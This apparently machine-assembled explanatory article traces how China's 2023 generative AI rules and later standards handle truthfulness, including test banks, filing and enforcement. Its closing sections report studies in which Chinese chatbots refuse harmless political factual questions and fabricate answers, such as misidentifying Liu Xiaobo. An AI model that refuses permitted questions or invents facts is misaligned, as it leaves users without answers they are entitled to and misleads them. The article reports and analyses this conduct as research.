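# Accuracy and Truthfulness Requirements in China's 2023 Generative AI Interim Measures

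## The April 2023 draft and its demand for true content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require anyone who offers a chatbot, image generator or similar service to the public to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of its output. The draft that the country's internet regulator published on 11 April 2023 went much further, requiring generated content to be "true and accurate".

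The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote the draft alone, although six other agencies later joined it in issuing the final text. In *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Webster and Toner collected the first reactions of China specialists in April 2023. One of them, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, pointed out that the CAC has held primary authority over online content since 2014 and has issued very similar rules for every kind of it, with lists of banned content, liability for the large service providers, and security requirements. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also describes the CAC, whose main business is cybersecurity and information control, as path dependent. In April 2023 the CAC applied tools it had built for websites and platforms that carry people's writing to software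 that generates text.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, classifies the Measures as departmental rules. Such rules rank below laws, which the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass, and administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues. Departmental rules bind companies, but they must conform to both and rely on the statutes above them for serious penalties.

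The draft also required content to reflect the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations called the term "nebulous" in the collection by Webster and Toner. Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, expected the CAC to interpret it according to political priorities. Whether content is true does not determine whether it conforms to these values, so the demand for truth added a separate restriction.

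Language models are also poorly suited to meeting this demand. A model generates text one small piece at a time, computing which piece is likely to come next from patterns in its training text and then picking one. Unless the developer adds a search tool or some other check, no step tests whether the text is true. The output is usually correct when the training text states a fact often and consistently, but the model writes just as fluently when the fact is rare or the sources conflict. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called hallucination. Duan, Cai and Zou (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, called it "confident nonsense" and attributed it to divergences in the source material and to errors in decoding, the stage at which the model turns its calculations into words.

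Whether each such error breaks the law depends on the kind of duty the law imposes. A tutor who guarantees that a pupil will pass an exam has a duty of result, and breaks the promise if the pupil fails, however good the lessons were. A tutor who promises only to prepare each lesson properly and mark the practice papers has a duty of conduct, and can keep that promise even if the pupil fails.

### What the draft required, clause by clause

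Article 4 dealt with falsehood in two places. Its first paragraph, on the Core Socialist Values, prohibited generated content from containing "false information", along with subversion of state power, incitement of separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. The fourth paragraph, in Huang, Toner and colleagues' *Translation* (2023), required generated content to be "true and accurate" and providers to adopt measures to prevent false information. By itself, the order to adopt measures would have been a duty of conduct, but the draft also required the content to be true. A provider that had taken every conceivable precaution would therefore still have been in breach after one false answer.

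Article 5 gave providers the responsibility of the content's producer, so a company would have been legally responsible for its chatbot's false statements as if they were its own. It defined providers as the organisations and individuals that use generative AI to offer services such as chat or image generation, including those that let others generate content through a programming interface. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, then also an OpenAI board member, observed in the April collection that this would make the original developer liable even for problems caused by a client company's app design.

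Article 7 covered training data. It required providers to "be able to ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", both for pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and for later training that adjusts its behaviour. This was another duty of result, but meeting it would not have secured compliance with Article 4, because a model trained only on true sentences can still combine them into a false one.

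Article 15 applied when a provider found non-conforming content during operations or a user reported it. The provider had to filter the content and, within three months, prevent the model from generating it again through methods such as "optimization training". The article made no exception to this deadline.

Article 20 made the draft's own penalties secondary to those in existing law, which reflects the low rank of the Measures. Authorities were to punish violations first under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other laws and administrative regulations. Only where those had no applicable provision could authorities use the draft to issue a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the violation by a set date. If the provider refused or the circumstances were serious, they were to suspend or terminate the service and impose a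 fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Irene Zhang put the fine at roughly 1,500 to 14,600 US dollars and thought it not harsh, though she noted that criminal investigation remained possible. For a company with millions of users, suspension or termination would have mattered far more than the fine.

### One wrong address

A school-leaver might ask a chatbot where a university is and get the address of a campus that the university left years ago. (A lawsuit over a university campus later reached a Chinese court.) Nobody intended the error, and the user may lose no more than an afternoon.

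Under the draft, the answer breached Article 4(4) as soon as it appeared on the screen, because it was inaccurate. It less clearly breached the ban on "false information" in Article 4(1), because the draft did not define the term. The ban covered the answer if the term meant any untrue statement, but not if it meant only rumours and fabrications that disturb public order, as the other items in the list might suggest. Article 5 made the provider responsible as the producer of the content, even though the school-leaver had prompted it.

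Article 7 is the most awkward clause to apply. The old address probably came from web pages that were correct when they were written. To "ensure" accuracy, a provider would have had to find every such page among billions and remove or date it. If the training data contained only the current address and the model still produced the wrong one, the provider would have breached Article 4(4) but not Article 7.

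Once the provider knew of the error, Article 13 required it to stop generating the content and keep the harm from spreading. Under Article 18, the user could also report the matter directly to the CAC. A filter that blocks the old street name would have dealt with the immediate problem, but Article 15 also required that the error not recur after three months. A model does not store an address in one place where an engineer can correct it, so the same mistake may return when a user phrases the question differently. Duan and colleagues expected this requirement to cause trouble because providers had difficulty tracing offending content to its source and retraining a model to prevent it from recurring.

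A fine for the address alone was unlikely. If no higher law covered the matter, the provider faced a warning or an order to correct, and a fine only if it refused or the case was serious. The draft was therefore absolute about what counted as a breach but much milder in its penalties. Much of the argument during the consultation was about what should count as a breach.

### Could any model comply?

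The CAC took comments on the draft until 10 May 2023, but doubts about it appeared within a day of its release. On 12 April, Gao Fuping, who directs a data law research centre at East China University of Political Science and Law, said in Yicai Global's *Controlling AIGC Tools Is Impossible for Now, Chinese Data Law Expert Says* that generative AI models deliver content in an "intelligent and random" way. He was discussing control over the models in general, but his reasoning also applies to truthfulness. Two days later, Irene Zhang applied it to Baidu's chatbot ERNIE, saying the public version was "simply not able to fully comply" with the draft's demands for factual accuracy.

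Law firms reached similar conclusions in more careful language. Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023), a bilingual commentary from the consultation period, called it "practically impossible" to ensure that generated content is true, since providers have few effective means of controlling what a black-box model produces. Duan and colleagues warned in May of "onerous duties" if regulators put too much weight on truthfulness. On 10 July, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2023) still described the rule as "a potentially insurmountable hurdle for AI chatbots to clear".

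Critics also found it unclear what compliance would look like. Kimball Chen, a student editor at the research project DigiChina, asked in the Webster and Toner collection whether an answer has to be complete to be true, since a partial answer can mislead as badly as a false one. Sheehan wrote in the same collection that the requirement makes sense for language models but not for generated images. PwC's *创新与治理* (2023) ("Innovation and Governance"), an April commentary written with the Hong Kong law firm Tiang & Partners, argued that generated content is to some degree creative and that no single standard can determine whether it is "true and accurate". The firms proposed warning users about content that is novel or hard to trace by labeling it, which is a more modest goal than making the content true.

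The data clause drew at least as much criticism as the output clause. In June, Sun and Zeng (2023) reported in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* that industry representatives and lawyers doubted whether anyone could guarantee authentic data when developers rely on the open internet and synthetic text. According to China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*, published around the same time, several groups of experts urged the CAC to adjust or remove the truth requirements in Articles 4 and 7. Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, considered it impractical to expect developers to verify the accuracy of training data. Zan Lingxiao, of a district prosecutor's office, objected on principle, arguing that the law should punish people who use generated content to spread misinformation and that neither the data nor the output needs to be true in itself.

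Companies also had commercial worries. MLex's *China's draft generative AI rules could dampen AI progress* (2023) reported on 12 April that unnamed practitioners thought the obligations might hold back an industry already behind its Western competitors. The three-month rule looked expensive. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explained in July that the rule would have forced providers to fine-tune models, including older ones, outside their normal development cycles, and that the burden would have fallen hardest on open-source developers.

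The draft had defenders too. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, told Yicai Global in April that its quick publication showed mature and agile supervision, and he praised its attention to risk throughout a product's life. In the China Daily of 8 May, Chen Zhi of the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development wrote that the draft balanced safety with development. He listed falsehood first among his concerns because models can quickly produce misleading material in bulk and people cannot tell whether it is real. In *Experts' take on AI service management*, printed next to Chen's article, Liu (2023) called for accurate, interpretable AI that does not generate erroneous content. Fang Binxing, an engineer known as the father of China's Great Firewall, wanted control for a more political reason. China Policy recorded his concern that chatbots might manipulate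 their users, which would threaten the state.

These are reasons to want fewer falsehoods, but none of the four argued that an existing model could avoid them altogether. Toner came closest to finding a practical benefit. She thought the data clause might push Chinese teams to build better filtering tools, but that they would more likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors. Irene Zhang read the text most charitably. She took the three months in Article 15 as a grace period, a sign that the authorities knew models would err and wanted to avoid shutting down too many products. The layered penalties fit that reading, but the rule is then tolerable only if the regulator can be trusted not to apply Article 4 as written. Every provider would break it daily, so the regulator could choose whom to punish.

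The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) seems to have listened to the critics with the most at stake. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attribute several of the later changes to feedback from legal experts, from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes under the industry ministry. The CAC approved the Interim Measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, only thirteen days after comments closed, according to the order at the head of the official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Commentators went on debating the April wording into July.

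## What changed in the final text of July 2023

The Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other agencies published on 13 July 2023, no longer required generated content to be true. Four other changes affect what providers must do about false output, and nearly all of them loosen the draft's requirements. The table quotes the changed words from English versions of the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

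| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Art. 4(4): "shall be true and accurate" | Art. 4(5): "effective measures" to "increase the accuracy and reliability" |
| Banned falsehood | Art. 4(1): "false information" (虚假信息) | Art. 4(1): "fake and harmful information" (虚假有害信息) |
| Training data | Art. 7(4): "ensure" | Art. 7(4): "effective measures to increase" |
| Correction | Art. 15: content that "does not conform to the requirements of these Measures"; "within three months" | Art. 14: "illegal content"; "promptly" |
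| The rules' own penalties | Art. 20: "suspension or termination", with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: "suspend"; no fine |

### The accuracy duty in Article 4(5)

Article 4(5) requires effective measures, "based on the characteristics of the service type", to make a service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. It sets no minimum level of accuracy and no deadline, so one false answer does not put a provider in breach, although it would have under the draft. A provider that took no measures would be in breach even if its model were usually right.

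The final text drops "true" (真实) from the clause on output, although Zhong Lun's side-by-side comparison of the Chinese texts shows that the word remains in the clause on training data. The final text also adds "reliability" (可靠性), which describes a system better than it describes a single statement, since a service can be reliable overall and still get some answers wrong.

The words about service type address an objection from the consultation that a truth requirement makes little sense for images. They let a regulator expect more from a service that answers medical questions than from one that writes fairy tales. The Measures do not list the types, but Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious graded management by category", and Article 16 leaves the rules for each category to the competent departments. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023)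 thought the draft EU AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, may have inspired this approach. The China Project traced it to local AI rules in Shenzhen.

Lawyers disagree about how much the word "effective" requires of providers. *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures*, from the British law firm Slaughter and May, describes a move from outcome-based requirements to a "process-based standard", and Sun and Zeng likewise see a duty of conduct. Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, argue that liability is still based on outcomes. They say Chinese law usually judges "effective measures" by their results, citing the noise pollution law, which tells anyone who emits noise to take effective measures to prevent and reduce it. They add that the Measures do not exempt a provider that took sufficient care.

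This argument is weaker for accuracy than for the rest of Article 4. Abiri and Huang say the measures must "guarantee the truthfulness of the outcome", but Article 4(5) refers only to increasing accuracy. Even a regulator who judged by results would have to ask whether errors had become rarer, and one wrong answer is poor evidence of that. A duty of conduct also needs no separate exemption for careful providers, because they have already met it. The noise comparison still has some force, since a fact-checking filter that caught nothing would hardly be an effective measure.

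### Is falsehood alone still banned?

The draft banned "false information". The final Article 4(1) forbids generating 虚假有害信息等法律、行政法规禁止的内容, "false harmful information and other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit". The Chinese has no "and" or "or" between "false" and "harmful". The most natural reading is that the information must be both, and The China Project read it that way, seeing the change as an acknowledgement that even the best models hallucinate. A stricter reader could take the phrase to cover information that is either false or harmful.

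This ambiguity matters less because the end of the clause ties the list to content that a law or administrative regulation already prohibits. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, forbids fabricating or spreading false information to disturb economic and social order, but not giving someone an out-of-date address. An ordinary factual error therefore probably falls outside Article 4(1), even on the stricter reading of the adjectives.

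The journal article *生成式人工智能虚假信息风险与治理研究* ("Research on Risk and Governance of the Disinformation by Generative Artificial Intelligence") says the Measures explicitly forbid generating false information. Abiri and Huang summarise Article 4 in much the same way, but both summaries leave out the word "harmful". The journal article also criticises the Measures for not specifying who should supervise false information or who is liable for it, which would make a blanket ban hard to apply.

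A false statement can still breach Article 4 under clause 4, which forbids infringing other people's reputation, honour and privacy and does not limit this duty to taking effective measures. A chatbot may breach the clause by inventing a criminal record for a real person, but would not by inventing a date in medieval history.

### Training data, correction and penalties

The draft required developers to "ensure" the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. Article 7(4) of the final text requires them to take effective measures to increase these qualities. A developer can meet this requirement by, for example, removing unreliable websites and duplicates, without vouching for each of the billions of pages that remain. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, published by MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the clause as watered down.

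The final text is slightly stricter about data labelling, in which people tag or rate examples for a model to learn from. The draft already required clear rules, staff training and spot checks, and Article 8 of the final text adds an assessment of labelling quality. Under Article 19, providers must also explain the sources, scale and types of their training data when regulators inspect them, so a regulator can ask what a provider has done to improve its data.

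For everyday errors, the most important change is to the correction duty. The draft required providers to correct any output that did not conform to the Measures, including anything untrue. Article 14 of the final text applies only when a provider discovers "illegal content" (违法内容). The provider must then promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The Measures do not define illegal content. Sun and Zeng think it probably means the content prohibited by Article 4(1). That does not cover an answer that is wrong but lawful. The accuracy duty in Article 4(5) does not make such an answer illegal either, because it regulates the measures a provider takes, not each sentence the model produces.

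For illegal content, the final text replaces the three-month limit for retraining with "promptly." Duan, Cai and Jin see more flexibility for providers, who no longer face a fixed date. But the three months were also a grace period, and "promptly" may mean much sooner. The final text also adds a duty to report to the authorities.

The school-leaver who gets the old address of a university campus is in a weaker position than under the draft. The provider does not have to block the answer, retrain the model or tell a regulator. Under Article 15 it must offer an easy way to complain, deal with complaints promptly and report the outcome, but the article does not require it to correct the mistake. The school-leaver can also complain to the authorities under Article 18 if the service breaks the Measures. To succeed, they would have to show that the provider had taken no effective steps to prevent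 errors, and a single wrong address would rarely be enough.

Penalties became milder too. As in the draft, Article 21 requires regulators to apply higher laws first, and it adds the law on scientific and technological progress to the three that the draft named. None of these laws sets a general standard of accuracy for a chatbot's answers, so a provider that neglects accuracy mainly faces the fallback penalties of a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem by a set date. If the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, regulators must order it to suspend the service. The Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* confirms that the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan was removed. The power to terminate a service was also removed.

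### Does Article 4 put politics above truth?

The opening words of Article 4 apply to both providing and using generative AI services, while the draft covered only providing them. Sun and Zeng conclude that users must also refrain from creating prohibited content. The accuracy clause, one of five in the article, fits users badly, since someone typing a question cannot make the model more accurate or transparent. Article 21 sets penalties only for providers, but under Article 14, users who break the law with a service risk a warning, restricted functions or the loss of their account.

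The first clause requires everyone it covers to uphold the Core Socialist Values and forbids generating the prohibited content. The fifth and last asks for better transparency and accuracy. This order may suggest that the drafters ranked political conformity above truth. *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, takes a similar view of the Measures as a whole, citing the values clause and the security assessments as signs that information control remains "a top priority".

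The order of the clauses is weak evidence for this. The values already came first in the April draft, when the requirement of truth was absolute, and accuracy has only moved from fourth place to fifth. Article 4(2), on discrimination, requires only "effective measures" to prevent it, while the later clauses on unfair competition and other people's rights contain flat prohibitions. The values clause also changed. The April draft required generated content to "reflect" (体现) the values, whereas the final text requires providers and users to "uphold" (坚持) them.

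There are also legal and practical reasons to treat banned content and inaccuracy differently. Article 4(1) largely repeats bans from higher laws, which the seven agencies could not relax in a departmental rule. They could relax the demand for truthful output because it was the CAC's own addition. A provider can also filter forbidden subjects or train a model to decline them, but it cannot do this for every subject on which the model might be mistaken, because the model could then discuss very little.

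The consequences of a breach are better evidence that political conformity prevails when it conflicts with accuracy. A provider must stop prohibited content, correct the model and report to the authorities when it discovers such content, but not when it discovers a harmless error. Article 4(1) also bans content that harms the nation's image, with no exception for accurate statements. If a true answer falls under that ban, the provider must withhold it, and doing so does not breach the duty to increase accuracy. This priority holds even if the drafters softened the accuracy clause for purely technical reasons.

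### Who owes the duty

The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. The Chinese draft already contained the words "to the public", although The China Project calls them an important addition. Article 2 of the final text adds an express exemption for companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. MERICS gives medical diagnosis and industrial automation as examples. A hospital's internal diagnostic model would therefore be exempt from the accuracy duty, although its mistakes could do far more harm than a wrong address from a public chatbot. Other laws may still apply to it. Article 2 also requires providers to follow any separate rules for news, publishing, film and artistic creation.

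It is unclear who counts as "the public". Sun and Zeng point to an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported exempting both internal use and the supply of the technology between such organisations. Abiri and Huang argue that in Chinese law the public includes companies, as long as the customers are not fixed in advance. On their view, a model that any business can sign up for would be a public service. As in the draft, a company that offers its model through a programming interface counts as a provider.

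Article 9 gives providers responsibility "as the producers of online information content in accordance with law". The draft had called them producers of the generated content, a term that Sun and Zeng describe as new and undefined. The final wording comes from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, which define producers as the people and organisations that create, copy or publish such content. Those rules forbid producers from making illegal content and require them to prevent other undesirable material, such as headlines that grossly misrepresent the text below. Abiri and Huang infer that a provider must accept legal liability when its output contains "false data".

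That inference probably goes too far for honest mistakes. The words "in accordance with law" make the provider answerable for breaking a producer's existing legal duties, but do not by themselves create a new duty never to be wrong. Sun and Zeng still find the scope unclear, because the user's prompt helps determine the content, which the 2019 rules did not foresee. Article 9 also requires a service agreement with registered users. A provider can warn there that answers may be false, but Sun and Zeng conclude that it cannot pass all its liability to the user this way.

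### Why the agencies softened the text

Critics are on record asking for most of these changes before they were made, but the causal link is mostly inference. Duan, Cai and Jin state flatly that public feedback led to the revisions. MERICS counts the Measures among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history and credits public comments and industry concerns. Sun and Zeng write only that several changes "appear attributable" to such feedback, and The China Project calls industry consultation the "likely" reason. None of them quotes a CAC official connecting a particular comment with a change.

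The evidence for private lobbying is weaker. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes roundtables and articles in which Chinese scholars proposed softer wording, and adds that Baidu and other large companies "quietly lobbied" for similar changes. For the lobbying claim, it cites a Wall Street Journal article on the launch of Baidu's chatbot, published on 16 March 2023, almost four weeks before the draft came out. Baidu may well have lobbied, but that article is not evidence that it lobbied against this draft.

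More agencies signed the final text than the draft, but their effect on it is harder to establish. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, signed second, after the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a measure of influence, and The China Project expected the science ministry to act as a counterweight to the CAC. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explained in 2024 that the CAC often issues drafts under its name alone and other ministries join later. Three agencies co-signed its final rules on recommendation algorithms. Sheehan thought one of them, the market regulator, was probably behind a new clause against monopolies in those rules, so a co-signatory can change a text. There is no similar evidence for the accuracy clause. The order issuing the measures, at the head of the official Chinese text, records that the other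 six agencies consented, but not when. It is unclear whether they shaped the new wording or accepted what the CAC had already revised.

Growth policy is the broadest explanation for the changes. The Carnegie Endowment points to weak growth in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023, American restrictions on advanced chips and the shock of ChatGPT. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) notes that Premier Li Qiang had met and encouraged the big internet companies only the day before the Measures came out. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a Japanese study of China's balance between regulation and innovation, describes a sudden turn towards innovation. Zhang also sees the Measures as a way to enable the industry, and finds that they offer the public little protection.

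Abiri and Huang disagree, reading even the final text as an attempt to slow generative AI down. Their case depends heavily on liability for outcomes, the part of the draft that the agencies changed most. It also does not explain why the agencies removed the fines and exempted research. The government's question-and-answer document on the Measures fits the growth explanation better. It quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to value the development of general-purpose AI and foster innovation while guarding against risks. It also lists the spread of false information among the problems that made rules necessary, and repeats the new accuracy clause without explaining why it replaced the old one.

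## How regulators define, test and enforce accuracy

The Interim Measures do not define accuracy or reliability. National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, defined them on 29 February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. The document sets basic safety requirements in support of the Measures, and providers use it to assess a service before filing the service with regulators. A national standard based on the document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

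### What counts as accurate

Section 6(c) of AGORA's translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) requires providers to take technical measures to make output respond better to the user's intent, conform more closely to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and contain fewer errors. Section 6(d) ties reliability to a sensible format and a higher share of useful content, so that answers help the user more. Neither section sets a numerical target.

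Only some of these requirements concern truth. A model that misunderstands a question and gives a true answer to a different one does badly on the first aim. A well-organised answer can be reliable in the sense of 6(d) and still contain a mistake. Only the requirement to reduce errors covers the case of the school-leaver who gets a university's old address, because the location of a campus is not a matter of science or mainstream perception. A tool that looks up current web pages would be one suitable measure.

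The phrase "mainstream perception" is a problem when most people are wrong. Many people, for example, believe that antibiotics cure colds. A provider can defend a model that corrects this belief under Section 6(c), because that section joins scientific knowledge and mainstream perception with "and" and also calls for fewer errors. The wording is looser in Appendix A, which lists 31 safety risks. Risk A.5(a) covers content grossly inconsistent with scientific knowledge "or" mainstream perception. Read literally, it could cover a medical chatbot's answer that contradicts a popular mistake. The clause makes sense only if "mainstream" means the prevailing view among people who know the subject, but the document does not define the word.

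That reading works for medicine but less well for Chinese politics and recent history, where censorship affects which views can become mainstream. If the official account of an event is false, a model that repeats it still conforms to mainstream perception. A model that contradicts it with a true account may be judged less accurate, and may also be seen as harming the national image, a risk Appendix A lists separately. The instruction to reduce errors favors the true account, but the document does not specify who decides what an error is.

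### What the national standard kept and changed

The national standard repeats both definitions in sections 5.2(b) and 5.2(c), according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The standard still does not define "mainstream perception". Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which are subject to the standard, helped draft it.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) is a recommended standard, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. The list of risks was a binding appendix in 2024, but the Chinese text of the new standard labels it informative (资料性). The test methods are in a second informative appendix. The standard also adds financial information services to the sensitive uses in A.5 and drops an instruction to guide models towards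 "positive" content.

Under the appendix on test methods, the assessor checks whether the company's internal rules include accuracy and reliability requirements, and whether its technical plan contains measures to improve both. If either is missing, the service fails the assessment of model output. The method does not include asking the model a general set of factual questions and counting the wrong answers, so a company with a mediocre model can pass this item if its rules and plan meet these requirements.

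The rules on training data are also lenient about falsehood. Under both documents, a provider must reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category drawn mainly from risks A.1 to A.4. This category excludes the inaccurate content in A.5, so a website full of old campus addresses would pass. When people label examples to teach a model a task, the provider must have a batch relabelled if a spot check finds inaccuracies, but must discard it if the check finds illegal content.

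CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly. This doubt applies less to the accuracy clause because it requires so little.

### The arithmetic of the test bank

To test a model for the 31 risks, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The 2024 technical document sets a minimum number for each risk, which gives the following totals.

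| Risks in Appendix A | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1: content against the Core Socialist Values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| A.2: discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| A.3: commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| A.4: violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| A.5: inaccurate or unreliable content in certain services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 31 | | 1,130 |

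In a 2,000-question bank, at least 850 questions must cover values and discrimination, and at least 40, or 2 percent, must cover the two risks in A.5. The provider can distribute 870 of the questions as it likes.

A.5 also applies only to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling, automatic control and critical infrastructure. For these services, it covers only grossly inaccurate content and content that has no gross errors but cannot help the user. It does not cover a wrong address from a general chatbot. The chatbot's provider must still write the 40 questions because the question bank has to cover all 31 risks, but it is unclear how to score those questions when A.5 does not cover the service.

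The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk. This pass rate applies to the whole sample, not to each risk separately, so up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 may fail. If the provider wrote only the minimum 40 questions for A.5, its model could get all of them wrong and still pass. It could also fail the minimum 50 questions on "false and harmful information", which belongs to A.1, because the total would be only 90 failures.

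The calculation gives the same result under the national standard, which has 850 questions for A.1 and A.2, 40 for A.5 and a pass rate of 90 percent. The question bank must now cover every language and medium that the service supports. The standard sets the pass rate in its main text but the size of the bank in an informative appendix. The numbers were also recommendations in the 2024 technical document, which introduces them with "should", and a provider that misses a recommendation can still get a clean overall result.

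Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of another 300 that it should answer. The bank of questions it should answer covers 13 topics, including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider cannot pass by blocking all of politics. This test measures only whether the model answers, so a false account of a historical event counts as an answer. Such an account fails the content test only if it also shows one of the 31 risks.

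### From self-assessment to filing number

Filing is compulsory for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, this generally includes every generative AI product open to the public. A company whose app merely calls a model that another company has already filed must register with its local cyberspace office but doesn't have to go through the full filing procedure.

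The provider first assesses its service against the technical requirements or hires an outside agency to do so. Under the 2024 technical document, it marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. If it fails a provision, it can show that a different measure achieves the same effect, or describe what it has tried and how it plans to comply. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report, so named managers vouch for the company's accuracy measures. The national standard does not repeat the signature rule.

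The provincial cyberspace office then receives the application and passes it up to the CAC, according to a filing guide from the Guangzhou city government. The authorities also test the model themselves. ChinaTalk describes multiple cycles of testing and contrasts them with the older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. The official tests seem to focus on politics. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the Carnegie Endowment's finding that CAC teams concentrated on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries.

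If the filing succeeds, the CAC publishes the service's details and filing number. The provider must display the model's name and filing number in the product and reassess the service after a major update.

Providers had completed filing for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, so filings rose by two thirds in ten months and registrations more than doubled. The CAC's latest notice, published on 20 November 2026, names the Interim Measures as the basis for filing, so they were still in use more than three years after they took effect. It mentions no amendment or replacement.

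### What authorities have punished

From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. According to the CAC's own account, quoted by Pan and Xu, the model developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set stricter rules for collecting web pages, while 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. The CAC's stated reason for the data changes was that data should be lawful and compliant, though better sources may also make a model more accurate.

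Later actions dealt with falsehood more directly, but mostly targeted people who spread it rather than chatbots that gave wrong answers to sincere questions. In February 2026, cyberspace authorities cracked down on false information that carried no AI label, according to the February issue of an AI monthly from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The firm's June issue lists five cases from Shanxi province in which people used AI to make and spread rumours. It also lists a penalty, publicised by the Ministry of Public Security, for using a fake AI video of a police interview to attract customers.

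None of these actions punished a provider for inaccuracy alone. But they are only a sample of published enforcement, and a local office may have imposed such a penalty in another case.

The Cybersecurity Law, the first of the higher laws listed in the penalties clause, has been amended since 2023. *Regulating hallucination risks in large language models across their lifecycle* (Xu, 2026) dates the amendment to 28 October 2025 and its entry into force to 1 January 2026. The law's penalties apply to a false answer only if the answer is also content that the law prohibits.

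### How Chinese models answer political questions

If regulators test political answers most closely, the effects should appear first in those answers. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

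When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer far more often than the foreign models, whose refusal rates ranged from zero to 2.8 percent. BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent.

The results on accuracy are less clear-cut. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct one. DeepSeek had the highest rate of such answers, at about 22 percent, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8 percent, within the foreign models' range of 6 to 10 percent. Some of these answers avoided the subject or disputed the question, while others were fabricated. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

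Refusing harmless factual questions is hard to reconcile with the technical requirements, under which providers should answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to elicit illegal or unhealthy content. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that providers may refuse harmless questions anyway because they risk punishment for letting forbidden content through, and blocking too much costs less than filtering precisely.

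One experiment gave ten models the same requests set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, which general caution would not explain. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

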